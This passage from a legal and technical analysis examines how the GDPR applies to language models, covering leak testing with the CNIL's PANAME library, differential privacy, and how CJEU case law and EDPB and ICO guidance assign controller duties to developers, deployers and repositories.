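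Even a careful analysis can become outdated when researchers invent a better attack. The developer may then have to treat an extraction of personal data as a data breach and notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. The developer is not necessarily at fault if it documented its analysis properly and could not have foreseen the attack. The CNIL may still require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model, which would affect deployers that built services on it.

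Most companies have little experience of such tests. In *PANAME* (2025), the CNIL announced an auditing project and explained that the research was scattered, that published code needed considerable work before companies could use it, and that no standard framework existed. The CNIL's partners in the project are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a research project led by the institute Inria.

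CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of PANAME, an open-source library, on 7 December 2026, Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. The software connects to a model, sets up the test data, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and writes a report. It can work through a model's query interface or use the model's internal values. About thirty companies tried it before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The partners warn that a clean result can't definitively rule out leaks.

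CNIL's call for testers, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), raises two practical difficulties. Some attacks need "shadow models", stand-ins for the model under test, which a small firm may be unable to train. The testing may also itself count as processing personal data. Participants had to identify a legal basis, restrict access to the results and not use them to make decisions about individuals. If the firm obtained Anna's address to check whether the model had memorised it, it would hold her personal data even if the model did not contain any.

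### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the firm sends its model 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no personal data from the training set in the answers. If each prompt independently has probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. If the true leak rate were above 0.1%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. This 0.1% is called the 95% upper bound, and it is approximately three divided by the number of prompts.

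A leak rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 leaks in a million queries. The firm would need about three million clean prompts to bring the bound down to one in a million. It would also need to recognise leaks reliably, since a tester who overlooks half of them will record too many answers as clean.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the firm tested. If the firm took its prompts from ordinary customer emails, the test gives some evidence about accidental leaks during ordinary use, but much less about leaks to an attacker who writes prompts to extract training text.

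The result is even weaker for Anna. If the model prints her address whenever someone types her name, and one prompt in ten million contains her name, then 3,000 random prompts have a 0.03% chance of revealing the problem. The model would almost always pass the test, yet it would not meet the EDPB's requirement that the likelihood be insignificant "for any data subject".

Testing people instead would require a random sample from the training set, which the firm doesn't have. Even if it could sample 300 people and a thorough attack on each of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of people exposed would be about 1%. In a training set with details of 10 million people, up to 100,000 could still be exposed.

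The developer is in a much better position because it can search its training text for addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then calculate the probability that the model gives each one after a prompt with the person's name. This would take a lot of computation, though much less than training the model, and it would check individuals instead of an average. It would still miss details that the search did not find or that the model gives only after a different prompt. No sample of prompts can provide equally good evidence about "any data subject", so a developer that reports only a random test has left out the more relevant experiment.

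### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests check a finished model for leaks. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and it limits what an attack can reveal, even one that nobody has invented yet.

Let *D* be a training set and *D′* the same set with one record removed or added. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, so that *M*(*D*) is the model it happens to produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

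Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The same limit applies to anything someone later does with the model, including any prompt they give it. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

At ε = 2, the factor *e*² is about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the record has at most a 7.4% chance with it, plus δ. This limit is strong for details that are hard to guess, provided δ is tiny too. If a model trained without a certain page had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing Anna's address when asked for it, adding the page could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

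A developer can achieve this by changing the training step. For each record, the program calculates how the weights would have to change to make its text more probable, and it shrinks any change above a fixed limit. It then sums these changes over many records and adds random noise before updating the weights. No single record can change the weights much, and the noise hides whether a particular record was in the training data.

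The limit and the noise also weaken what the model learns from rare but useful text. The title of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) refers to a related problem, invented answers. Invented answers about real people would cause separate difficulties under the GDPR's accuracy principle.

Google has trained a whole language model with differential privacy and published the weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. When it came out, it was the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy, although it has only an eighth as many parameters as the firm's model. The paper also warns about the common shortcut of applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model. The guarantee then covers only the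 fine-tuning data, and calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security because the original training data is still at risk.

A guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In language model training, a record may be a sequence, meaning a stretch of text with a fixed maximum length. Anna's address is on 40 pages and so probably in about 40 sequences. To compare a training set that includes several of these sequences with one that includes none, we have to apply the limit once for each:

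| Sequences containing Anna's address | Total ε at 2 per sequence | Largest possible factor *e*^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 10 | 20 | about 485 million |
| 40 | 80 | about 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

With ten sequences, the one-in-a-billion chance of producing her address could rise to 49% plus δ, which also grows. With eleven or more, the formula allows any probability up to 100%. These are worst cases, so they don't show that the model has memorised her address, and noisy training may well have prevented it. But the guarantee no longer shows that it did, so the developer would need other evidence.

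The comparison in the EDPB's guidelines involves removing everything in the training set that relates to the person. For Anna, that means all 40 pages, but a guarantee for single sequences covers the removal of only one sequence. A developer could close this gap by treating all the data about one person as a single record. A hospital can do this because its files are already sorted by patient. On the open web, a developer would first have to find every page that mentions Anna and separate her from anyone else with the same name. A developer's statement that it used "differential privacy with ε = 2" is incomplete without the unit of protection, the value of δ and the stages of training covered by the guarantee.

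### What a deployer can check for itself

A firm with an open-weight model can test its copy as often as it likes, with PANAME or other software, and can calculate directly from the weights the probability that the model will output a particular detail. It can also trace which models its copy descends from with Genmod, a tool the CNIL updated in August 2026. Tracing is useful because a model on a download platform may be a fine-tuned version of another company's model, and that company may hold the most important documents.

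The firm can do the most to show anonymity for a version that it fine-tunes itself, because it has the added training data and can afford to repeat the fine-tuning without one customer's emails. It can then compare the two versions to apply the EDPB's test to that customer, but not to anyone whose data was in the original model.

The customer of a hosted model can usually test it only through prompts, within the provider's limits. The customer can't tell from these tests whether a result comes from the model or from the provider's filters. The provider may also replace the model later, which would make the results out of date. But the customer has less to prove, because it doesn't hold the weights.

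| Evidence | Deployer of an open-weight model | Deployer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Results of leak tests with prompts | Can produce them without a limit | Can produce them within the provider's limits |
| Probability of a known detail | Can calculate it from the weights | Needs an interface that reveals token probabilities |
| Training sources, filtering and removal of duplicates | Needs the developer's documents | Needs the developer's documents |
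| Differential privacy: ε, δ, unit and stages | Needs the developer's documents | Needs the developer's documents |
| Tests on people in the training set | Needs the developer's results | Needs the developer's results |

Neither deployer can confirm differential privacy by examining a model, because identical weight files could come from different training procedures. Both have to rely on the developer's records or an independent review of the training code. For attack tests, a useful report would include how many people the developer tested, how it chose them, which prompts it used and how often it obtained correct details about people who were not in the training set. Both deployers should also ask the developer to tell them if a later attack succeeds.

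A large customer may be able to write these demands into a contract. A small firm that downloads a free model usually has to accept what the developer has published or choose a different model. If the developer has published nothing of this kind, the firm would be safer assuming that the weights contain some personal data and working out whether it is a controller for that data.

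## Who is the controller once a model is shared

Even if the firm's copy of the model contains Anna's address, the firm has a controller's duties towards her only if it decides why and how to process the address. No court has ruled on whether choosing a model and keeping its file meets this test. The CJEU has developed the test in cases about websites, search engines and advertisements.

### How the law assigns roles

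The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) divide the means, or the "how", of processing into essential and non-essential. Only a controller may decide the essential means: which data an organisation processes, whose data, for how long, and who has access. A controller may leave non-essential means, such as the choice of hardware or software and the details of security, to a processor.

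A processor has no purpose of its own for the data it handles. In one of the Board's examples, an employer tells a payroll company whom to pay, how much and when. The payroll company picks its own software but is still a processor. It sends the same names and amounts to a bank, which is a controller because it decides for itself what data it needs and how long to keep it.

Organisations are joint controllers if each takes part in determining both the purposes and the means of the same processing. They can decide together or take separate decisions that complement each other. If they decide separately, an important sign of joint control is that the processing could not happen without both of them. Joint controllers have to agree who performs which duty. Their responsibility need not be equal, but a data subject can exercise her rights against either. Organisations are successive independent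 controllers if they process the same data one after another, each for its own purpose and with its own means.

These roles depend on the facts, whatever a contract calls them. The Board also wants authorities to interpret "controller" broadly so that there are no gaps in people's protection.

### Responsibility attaches to each operation

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics. The CJEU held that the company was a joint controller because it had created the page and set criteria for its audience, even though it never saw the data behind the statistics. The court added that merely using a social network does not make someone jointly responsible for the network's processing.

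*Fashion ID* (2019) limited such responsibility. An online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's Like button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards, because the shop had no say in the purposes or means of that processing. The court applied the same limit to earlier operations. The firm is therefore not a controller for the scraping of Anna's address, and the developer does not become a controller for everything the firm does with its copy.

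An organisation can still become a controller by reusing personal data that someone else collected. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected to search results that led to old newspaper notices about his debts. Google argued that it neither knew about nor controlled the personal data on other people's pages. The CJEU held that Google determined the purposes and means of its own indexing, which was additional to the newspaper's publication. In its response to the consultation on generative AI, the ICO (2024) warns developers not to assume that search engine cases carry over to their models. A search engine lists existing pages and lets people request delisting, whereas a generative model creates new text. These differences affect whether processing is lawful, but they do not obviously change whether someone who reuses data can be a separate controller.

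In *IAB Europe* (2024), an advertising association had written the rules for recording web users' consent choices in a code. The CJEU held that the association could be a joint controller for recording the choices, even without direct access to the data, if it influenced the processing for its own purposes and helped determine how it worked. The association was not automatically responsible for what websites and advertisers later did with the choices.

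The most recent judgment, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), concerned Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace for classified advertisements. An unidentified person posted an advertisement there that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her phone number and photographs used without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that Russmedia was a controller because the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. Before publishing, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent.

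Conventus Law reports that the court held Russmedia could be a controller even if it did not determine what the advertisement contained. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* presents it as combining established principles, including a broad concept of controller. An analysis on LexBlog considers it much more dependent on the facts, because Russmedia's terms gave it considerable freedom to exploit the advertisements commercially. Woods (2025) also notes doubts about how far the judgment applies to other situations. The narrower reading would help a firm that keeps its model private, since Russmedia published what it held.

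### The operations in a deployment

Because responsibility attaches to operations, "Is the deployer a controller?" can have several answers at once. The small firm might carry out five operations on personal data:

| Operation | What happens at the firm | People concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | The 16-gigabyte file stays on its server | Anna and others in the training text |
| Running the model | A program combines the weights with an email | The same people and those in the email |
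| Handling prompts | The firm feeds in customers' emails | Customers and anyone they mention |
| Handling outputs | Staff save, edit and send the drafts | Anyone a draft describes |
| Fine-tuning | The firm trains the model further on old emails | Past customers and anyone they mention |

The firm is clearly a controller for prompts, outputs and any fine-tuning it does for its own business, because it decided to answer customers with a model and chose which emails to use. If a draft contained Anna's address, the firm would be a controller for saving or sending that draft.

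None of this settles who is the controller for data in the weights. The prompts are about customers, and the firm holds them so that it can answer those customers. Anna's address came from the developer's training text, and the firm has no such reason to hold it. A legal basis for processing customers' emails would not cover her address.

Running the model is harder to classify than storing it. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model uses almost all of its weights to calculate every token. Any weights that encode Anna's address therefore help calculate every reply, though they have practically no effect on a message about a late parcel. A court could call that a use of her address or decide that only an output about her counts. The answer makes little difference to the firm, since storage is processing too, but it could matter to the customer of a hosted model, who doesn't store it.

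### Customers of hosted models

The provider of a hosted model decides what the weights contain, how long to keep them and who may query them. If one customer cancelled its subscription, the provider would keep storing the same file for its other customers. The storage is therefore separable from the customer's activities, and the EDPB treats that as a reason against joint control.

The customer is very unlikely to be a controller for the stored weights, though an authority that wanted to hold it responsible could cite a different passage of the guidelines. Relying on *Fashion ID*, the Board says that choosing another company's tool for one's own purposes is probably a joint decision on the means of processing. But in that case the shop's button sent Facebook data that Facebook would not otherwise have received from that website. A customer sends the provider only its prompts, and the provider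 already had Anna's address.

Joint control is more plausible when an answer reproduces the address. The disclosure needed both the model, which supplied the address, and the customer's prompt, which elicited it. The two companies' purposes would also be linked, since one sells answers and the other uses them.

The ICO favours joint control for much of the processing that takes place when a business deploys a hosted model. Its fifth call for evidence describes three possible roles for the developer at that stage: joint controller, processor, or product supplier that plays no part in the processing. The developer's role depends on who takes the overarching decisions about matters such as the type, categories and sources of the data.

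In the ICO's example, a law firm uses a language model to summarise documents. The firm decides the purpose and context of the processing, but the developer has already chosen the training data, architecture and safeguards, and those choices partly determine how the model will process the documents. A deployer that cannot understand or change those choices may be unable to manage the risks, even if a contract names it as the sole controller. The ICO advises such a deployer either to get enough information from the developer to make informed decisions, or to recognise that it lacks control over part of the processing and identify who controls that part. The ICO thinks the deployer and developer will often be better described as joint controllers than as controller and processor.

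This would prevent a provider from leaving all responsibility with customers who cannot see what they are responsible for. But a customer with no influence over the essential means of an operation is not a joint controller, even if the alternative would be inconvenient. For such an operation, the better conclusion is that the provider is the sole controller, which the ICO's second piece of advice allows.

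According to the ICO's December 2024 consultation response, developers accepted that they are controllers while they develop a model but mostly rejected that role once customers deploy it. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly argued that developers are then processors, because they have too little influence over the purposes and means of the processing. In an earlier part of the consultation, one large developer argued that deployers should be mainly responsible for handling people's data protection rights.

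The respondents' best argument against joint control is that only the customer knows why it is putting an email in a prompt and who is mentioned in it, and a provider with thousands of business customers cannot assess each one's purpose. Respondents also objected that joint control could delay answers to people who request their data, and that the stronger party might push its duties onto the weaker one. One technology company preferred contracts with defined roles and liabilities.

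The ICO kept its position. It replied that joint control does not mean equal responsibility for everything and that contracts cannot override the facts. It also rejected the argument that a developer is a processor when it uses customers' data to improve its own models, even if the customers benefit. Only 16 organisations and one member of the public answered this part of the consultation, so it gives little indication of how widely others share either view.

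The argument about prompts is sound, but it does not extend to the weights. The provider selected the training text and decided to keep the resulting model. Anna's claim about the stored address should therefore go to the provider, even if every customer is a controller for its own prompts.

### Firms that fine-tune a model

A firm that trains a downloaded model on its customers' emails decides which emails to include and what the new version is for, so it is the controller for that training and for anything the new version retains about those customers. The ICO considers that organisations that adapt open models on their own computers are likely to be separate controllers from the developer.

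When a provider fine-tunes a model for a customer, the ICO treats the provider as a processor if the customer has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions and the provider follows the customer's instructions. If the customer supplies the data but the provider largely decides how to use it, the ICO treats them as joint controllers. The same distinction applies when the provider then runs the adapted model for the customer. A provider that also uses the customer's prompts to train its general model does so for its own purpose, so it is a controller for that training.

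Fine-tuning also strengthens the case that the firm is a controller for Anna's address. The firm has created a new file, and whatever that file retains from the base model is there partly because the firm chose to build on it. But the developer chose to train on pages about Anna, and the firm may never have learned of that choice.

The fine-tuning method could affect this argument. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a new version of whatever the model held about Anna. Another method, which uses less computation, leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. A firm that stores the original file with an adapter beside it has done no more to Anna's address than a firm that only runs the model. It would be odd if the firm's duties to her depended heavily on which method it chose, and its decision to keep the original file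 is a better basis for those duties than the training.

### Cloud providers and model repositories

The small firm might keep its copy on a rented server. The EDPB gives the example of a hosting company that stores an employer's encrypted data. The host only stores the data and does not determine whether it is personal, but it is still a processor. Its customer remains the controller even if the host's standard terms cannot be negotiated.

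A processor acts on behalf of a controller, so if the firm were not a controller for Anna's address, the cloud provider could not be the firm's processor for it. The firm would normally still need a processing agreement with the provider if it also stored its customers' emails there.

A model repository does more, because it offers the file to the public. The ICO asked for evidence on whether such platforms are controllers, joint controllers or processors, but did not answer the question. A repository could argue that the developer decides what to upload, when to withdraw it and on what terms others may use it, while the platform only stores and delivers the file. Similarly, the EDPB does not consider email providers controllers for the contents of messages if they only transmit them.

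Anna can cite *Russmedia* in reply. The public gets a model's weights through the repository, much as it saw the advertisement through the marketplace, and the court did not require the marketplace's operator to have written or chosen the content. The comparison is closest if the repository ranks and promotes models, lets visitors run them on its website, or takes broad rights over uploaded files for its own business. A repository that only stores files and has few rights over them is more likely to be a processor, especially if courts adopt the narrower reading of the judgment.

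The duties in *Russmedia* would be difficult to apply to model repositories. Software or a moderator can recognise that an advertisement describes someone's sex life, but nobody can read a weight file that way, and a platform with hundreds of thousands of models could not run thorough extraction tests on all of them. It would have to depend on developers' documentation, or restrict models whose developers provided none. The EU's liability exemption for hosts would not release the platform from its data protection duties, since the CJEU held that Russmedia could not rely on the exemption to avoid its own.

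### Private users at home

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in purely personal or household activities. Someone who runs the same model on a laptop to plan holidays therefore has no controller duties for Anna's address, even if the weights contain it and the model prints it.

The exemption is narrow. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU refused to apply it to a woman who had published details about her colleagues on a website that anyone could read. A hobbyist who uploads an adapted copy of the model to a public repository would have the same difficulty. A self-employed translator who runs the model for clients on a home computer would also have difficulty relying on the exemption, because that use is professional.

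According to Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for household processing, so a developer cannot rely on its users' household exemption to avoid its own duties for publishing the weights.

### Developers that release their weights

A developer that publishes a model decides why and how to release it, so it is the controller for that disclosure if the weights contain personal data. The ICO expects the publication to be fair, lawful and transparent for the people concerned. If it would not be, the developer should first erase or anonymise those people's data. If the developer can do neither, the ICO recommends "structured access", in which technical and organisational measures limit what recipients can do. For example, the developer might let people query the model through an interface instead of giving them the weights.

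A developer that relies on legitimate interests also has to consider its lack of control over later uses. Some developers told the ICO that licences and terms of use control how deployers use a model. The ICO accepts these as an assurance only if they contain effective data protection requirements and the developer can demonstrate that deployers meet them. This is feasible with a few named business partners but much harder when people download the model anonymously, because the developer may not know who has it.

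After the release, the developer remains responsible for its own copy and for continuing to offer the download. It can withdraw the file and publish a warning, and it may have to notify deployers if it erases someone's data. Under *Fashion ID*, it is not a controller for later operations whose purposes and means it does not determine, such as the firm's daily use of the model to answer customers.

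Anna could argue from *IAB Europe* that a developer who sets detailed licence terms still shapes what deployers do. That argument would be stronger if the developer prescribed how deployers process data and benefited from the processing. A licence that only forbids certain uses gives the developer much less influence over the firm's purposes. The ICO also expects organisations that adapt open models with their own resources to define their purposes independently. The developer is therefore probably not a controller for the copy on the firm's server.

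### Firms that run downloaded weights

The firm decides whether to keep the file, how long to keep it and which employees may use it. It makes these decisions for its own business, without instructions from anyone else. If the weights contain personal data, these facts suggest that the firm is an independent controller, downstream of the developer.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models assumes that a deployer can be a controller for personal data retained in a model. In one of its scenarios, a model retains personal data, and a controller other than the developer processes that data when it deploys the model. The Board does not say that every deployer is a controller. Authorities must examine each party's role case by case, including whether the parties are joint controllers, and the parties should determine their roles before the processing starts.

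The firm can answer that it chose only how long to keep the data and who has access, while the developer made the other essential decisions, about which data to use and whose. The developer did make those decisions for the initial collection, and the ICO regards it as the controller for that stage, but nobody holds the firm responsible for that stage. A company that buys a mailing list doesn't choose the individual names either, but it decides whose details it will hold when it chooses the list.

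One of the EDPB's examples is more helpful to the firm. A company hires an outside specialist to fix a software bug, and concludes that the specialist is neither a processor nor a controller because any contact with personal data will be incidental and very limited. The firm's contact with Anna's address is incidental too. But the data in the example remains under the hiring company's control, and that company has to protect it against misuse by the specialist, whereas no other organisation has control over the firm's copy of the model.

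### Control over an unknown record

The firm's remaining argument is that it cannot decide why to process a record it doesn't know exists. In *Fashion ID*, as 5RB notes, the shop was fully aware that the button collected and disclosed personal data. In *Jehovah's Witnesses* (2018), the religious community knew in general terms that its members processed data about people they visited. The firm, by contrast, wanted a program that writes emails. If someone asked why it stores Anna's address, it could only reply that the address came with the model. Similarly, a business that buys a used server and hasn't noticed a stranger's customer list on the disk has hardly decided to keep that list.

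Anna's best reply is that a controller decides on an operation and need not know every record in it. A company that backs up 10,000 mailboxes decides to store all the messages, although nobody has read them all. The EDPB considers an organisation a controller even if it wrongly believes it has no personal data or does not deliberately target any. Google unsuccessfully relied on its lack of knowledge in *Google Spain*. Russmedia was a controller although an unidentified user had placed the advertisement and the company did not share that user's unlawful aims.

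These precedents do not fully answer the firm's argument. Google and Russmedia knew that they routinely handled people's details, whereas the firm may think of its model as ordinary software. But the firm also differs from the buyer of the used server, who had no reason to expect a customer list. Regulators have warned publicly that language models may contain personal data, so a business that downloads one can foresee that it may be storing some, even if it cannot tell whose.

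Anna's reply is stronger. The definition of a controller does not mention knowledge of individual records, and the firm takes every current decision about its copy. If the firm were not a controller for the address, probably nobody would be. The developer has no influence over that copy, and the firm cannot be a processor because it acts for no one else. A gap in protection is a reason to prefer a broader reading of the definition when it fits the words as well as a narrow one, though the gap does not by itself make an organisation a controller.

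The firm's ignorance still matters when an authority considers a penalty. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the CJEU held that authorities can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A firm that read the developer's documentation and had no sign of a problem would be in a much better position than one that ignored a published extraction test.

If Anna's address is identifiable in the weights, the firm is therefore probably an independent controller for storing it. It is not a joint controller with the developer, because the two did not decide together to keep this copy and each can go on storing its own without the other. The firm's responsibility for the address is less certain than its responsibility for its customers' emails, and a court could require that the firm had some awareness of the data. A defence based on lack of awareness would be much weaker if Anna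 sent the firm a prompt that reliably produced her address, because the firm would then know that the file it was keeping contained it.

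## What an unlawfully trained model means for its deployer

If the firm is a controller for Anna's address, it needs its own legal basis for storing the address. The developer may never have had one for scraping it. The Irish data protection authority asked how unlawful training by the developer affects whoever runs the model afterwards, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion answered with three scenarios. They differ in whether the model still contains personal data and whether the developer or someone else runs it.

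The Board uses "unlawful" to mean that the developer had no valid legal basis for the training. It did not analyse how other breaches, such as failing to tell people that the developer collected their data, would affect later use of the model.

### When the developer runs its own model

In the first scenario, a developer trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the same developer then runs it, perhaps as a chatbot. An order against the training would normally affect this later use too. If an authority orders the developer to delete certain data, the developer cannot keep processing that data through the model.

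Without such an order, the authority examines whether training the model and running it serve separate purposes. If they do, they are separate processing activities, and the authority has to decide how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of running the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the authority takes the earlier breach into account, because it may increase the risks to the people concerned and because they may not expect this further use of their data. The Board says only that the breach "may" make the later processing unlawful.

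The small firm would be in this scenario if it fine-tuned its model on old customer emails without a legal basis and then used the result. It would be the controller for both steps, so it could not say that it relied on another company's assurances.

### When another company runs the model

The firm is in the second scenario, where the developer trained the model unlawfully, the weights retain personal data, and a different controller now processes that data. The firm is not responsible for the scraping, but it must be able to demonstrate that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB wants authorities to consider whether the firm made an "appropriate assessment" of how the developer built the model.

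The Board says the firm should check, for example, where the data came from, including whether it came from a personal data breach such as a stolen customer database. The firm should also check whether an authority or a court has found that the developer infringed the GDPR. A public finding matters especially because the deployer then "could not ignore" the unlawful training.

How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk that the deployment creates for the people in the training data, not for the firm's customers. A program that drafts replies about late parcels creates little risk for Anna. A company that used the same model to compile background reports on named individuals would have to look much harder at where the model's information came from.

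The Board expects the assessment to "ascertain" that no unlawful processing took place, which is literally impossible for most deployers because they have never seen the trillions of tokens used in training. The rest of the passage fits a duty to make reasonable enquiries better than a guarantee, since the assessment it expects varies with risk and a guarantee would not. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* (2026) summarises the Board's position as saying that deployers can face enforcement if they fail to assess a third party's model. The opinion itself is milder. Authorities should take the assessment into account, but the opinion doesn't specify whether the lack of one would be enough for a penalty if the training turned out to be lawful.

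A supplier's declaration of conformity does not replace the assessment. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to sign one, and it must state that the system complies with EU data protection law. The Board regards this as a self-declaration that authorities may consider but that may not be conclusive. The firm is unlikely to have one, because it downloaded a bare model and uses it for a task that is not high-risk.

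This scenario fits customers of a hosted model less well, because the Board has in mind a controller that acquired the model and processes the retained data itself.

### How the breach counts in the legitimate interests test

The firm would most likely rely on legitimate interests, which has three conditions. The firm's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way of pursuing it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the firm's interest.

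Answering customers faster should pass the first step. Necessity is harder to show, because Anna's address contributes nothing to an email about a parcel. The firm would have to argue that it needs the model as a whole and cannot separate her address from the rest. That argument is weaker if the firm could use an equally good model whose developer removed addresses before training.

The developer's breach matters at the third step, where the EDPB mentions technical considerations and legal ones, including the nature and severity of the breach. Scraping public web pages after a superficial analysis of the legal basis is less serious than training on stolen medical files. The firm has a fair chance of passing if Anna's address came from public pages and the firm keeps its model private, but a much poorer one if the address came from a leaked police database.

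The technical considerations include filters and access limits that the developer built in and the deployer cannot bypass. These favour hosted models, because a firm that downloads a model can usually remove any safeguard. That firm would have to rely on its own measures and be able to show that it keeps them in place.

### When the model is anonymous before deployment

In the third scenario, the developer trains unlawfully but ensures the finished model is anonymous before anyone deploys it. If someone can demonstrate this, running the model involves no personal data from the training set, and the GDPR doesn't apply to the weights. The developer's breach also shouldn't affect whether the firm may process its customers' emails.

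The Hamburg Commissioner reaches this result for every language model because, in its view, weights never contain personal data, while the EDPB does so only for models with evidence of anonymity. A deployer in Hamburg that relied on the Commissioner's paper might therefore not assess a model's origin at all, and an authority that followed the EDPB could fault it for that.

Even if a model is anonymous, authorities can still act against its developer for the original scraping and for the processing that made the model anonymous. The measures the Board lists include erasing the model, but this would be hard to justify as proportionate if the model no longer exposed anyone's data.

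### Italy's ban on using unlawfully processed data

National law may be stricter. Article 2-decies of Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in violation of data protection rules. The EDPB cites it in a footnote as an example of a national rule that authorities may have to take into account, but does not explain how it would apply to a model.

The Board's second scenario depends partly on the deployer's conduct, so a firm in Milan that made careful enquiries and found nothing wrong might lawfully run a model that contains Anna's address. The Italian rule, Article 2-decies, applies to the data itself. On a strict reading, her address would remain unusable however careful the firm had been, and the firm might have to stop using the whole model because it cannot take the address out.

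A court could avoid so drastic a result by deciding that a firm does not "use" an address that is stored among billions of weights but never appears in an answer. A deployer could also argue that the GDPR sets out the legal bases for processing for the whole EU, so a national rule cannot forbid what Article 6 permits. If the weights are anonymous, the rule does not apply to them.

### What a deployer can find out about training data

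Each of these assessments requires information that developers often do not disclose. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, open for comments until 30 October 2026, could make more of it public. They are mainly for organisations that scrape data or reuse scraped datasets for training. Such an organisation usually cannot contact everyone whose data it collected, so it must instead publish the information it would have given them, including its precise sources. If a complete list of sources would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, the organisation should make the list as full as it can, describe the kinds of sources it left out and explain why. The EDPB calls it good practice to publish domain names and web addresses in searchable form, with the dates of collection.

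A searchable list would let the firm check whether the developer had scraped a site that sells leaked contact details. Anna could look for the 40 pages about her. But listing full web addresses is only good practice, so a developer can leave them out. The Board also acknowledges that the scraper itself may find it hard to tell what personal data it has collected and about whom.

Many developers train on datasets that someone else scraped. The European Data Protection Board's draft web scraping guidelines treat the scraper and the developer as separately responsible, in principle, and recommend that the developer tell people how to contact the original collector. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) suggests that companies acquiring such datasets consider checking where they came from. The deployer is further removed from the scraping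 than the developer, so the quality of its assessment depends on whether the developer checked the data's origin.

The draft also gives two examples that a deployer can use as a rough benchmark. In the first, a company that collects many public voice recordings for a voice generator, without protecting the training data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In the second, a developer of a text system uses only freely accessible material that people manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The Board considers that this developer may generally pass the balancing test. Anna's address would not meet this developer's criteria if other people had put it online.

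Another source is the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish, partly to help people enforce their rights. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the duty applies to models placed on the market from 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. A firm that runs an older model may therefore find no summary yet. Even a good summary only outlines the training data and cannot establish that the developer had a legal basis for using it.

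| What the firm needs to know | Where it can look | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training text | The developer's privacy notice and training summary | Individual pages and undisclosed sources |
| Use of breached data | News reports and documentation of named datasets | Breaches that nobody has linked to the model |
| Findings against the developer | Publications of authorities and courts | Unpublished decisions and cases that ended without a finding |
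| Which older models it descends from | The download page and tracing tools such as the CNIL's Genmod | Origins that the publisher did not record |

If a model might reveal sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, the draft guidelines would expect a controller that deploys it in an AI system to monitor its outputs constantly and to act immediately if such data appears, for example by strengthening filters or blocking certain prompts. This expectation is part of a narrow argument that the EDPB takes from a CJEU judgment on search engines. The argument is that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a developer that collected such data incidentally, but only within the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

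British deployers have less guidance. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the ICO's 2024 response on generative AI was more detailed than the EDPB's opinion in other respects but did not address whether a developer's unlawful training affects a deployer.

### Orders that could reach a deployer

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer or temporarily restrict its processing. It can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The EDPB requires such an order to be proportionate. Authorities may weigh the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the volume of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of erasure. They may also accept a milder remedy, such as retraining the model. They can order the erasure of unlawfully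 processed data on their own initiative, without a complaint from Anna.

The effect on a deployer depends on how it obtained the model. If a provider has to erase a hosted model, deployers that use it lose the service, even if they had no responsibility for the weights. If the developer of an open-weight model has to erase it, a deployer's own copy keeps working, because the order binds only the developer. An authority would have to take separate action against the deployer to remove that copy.

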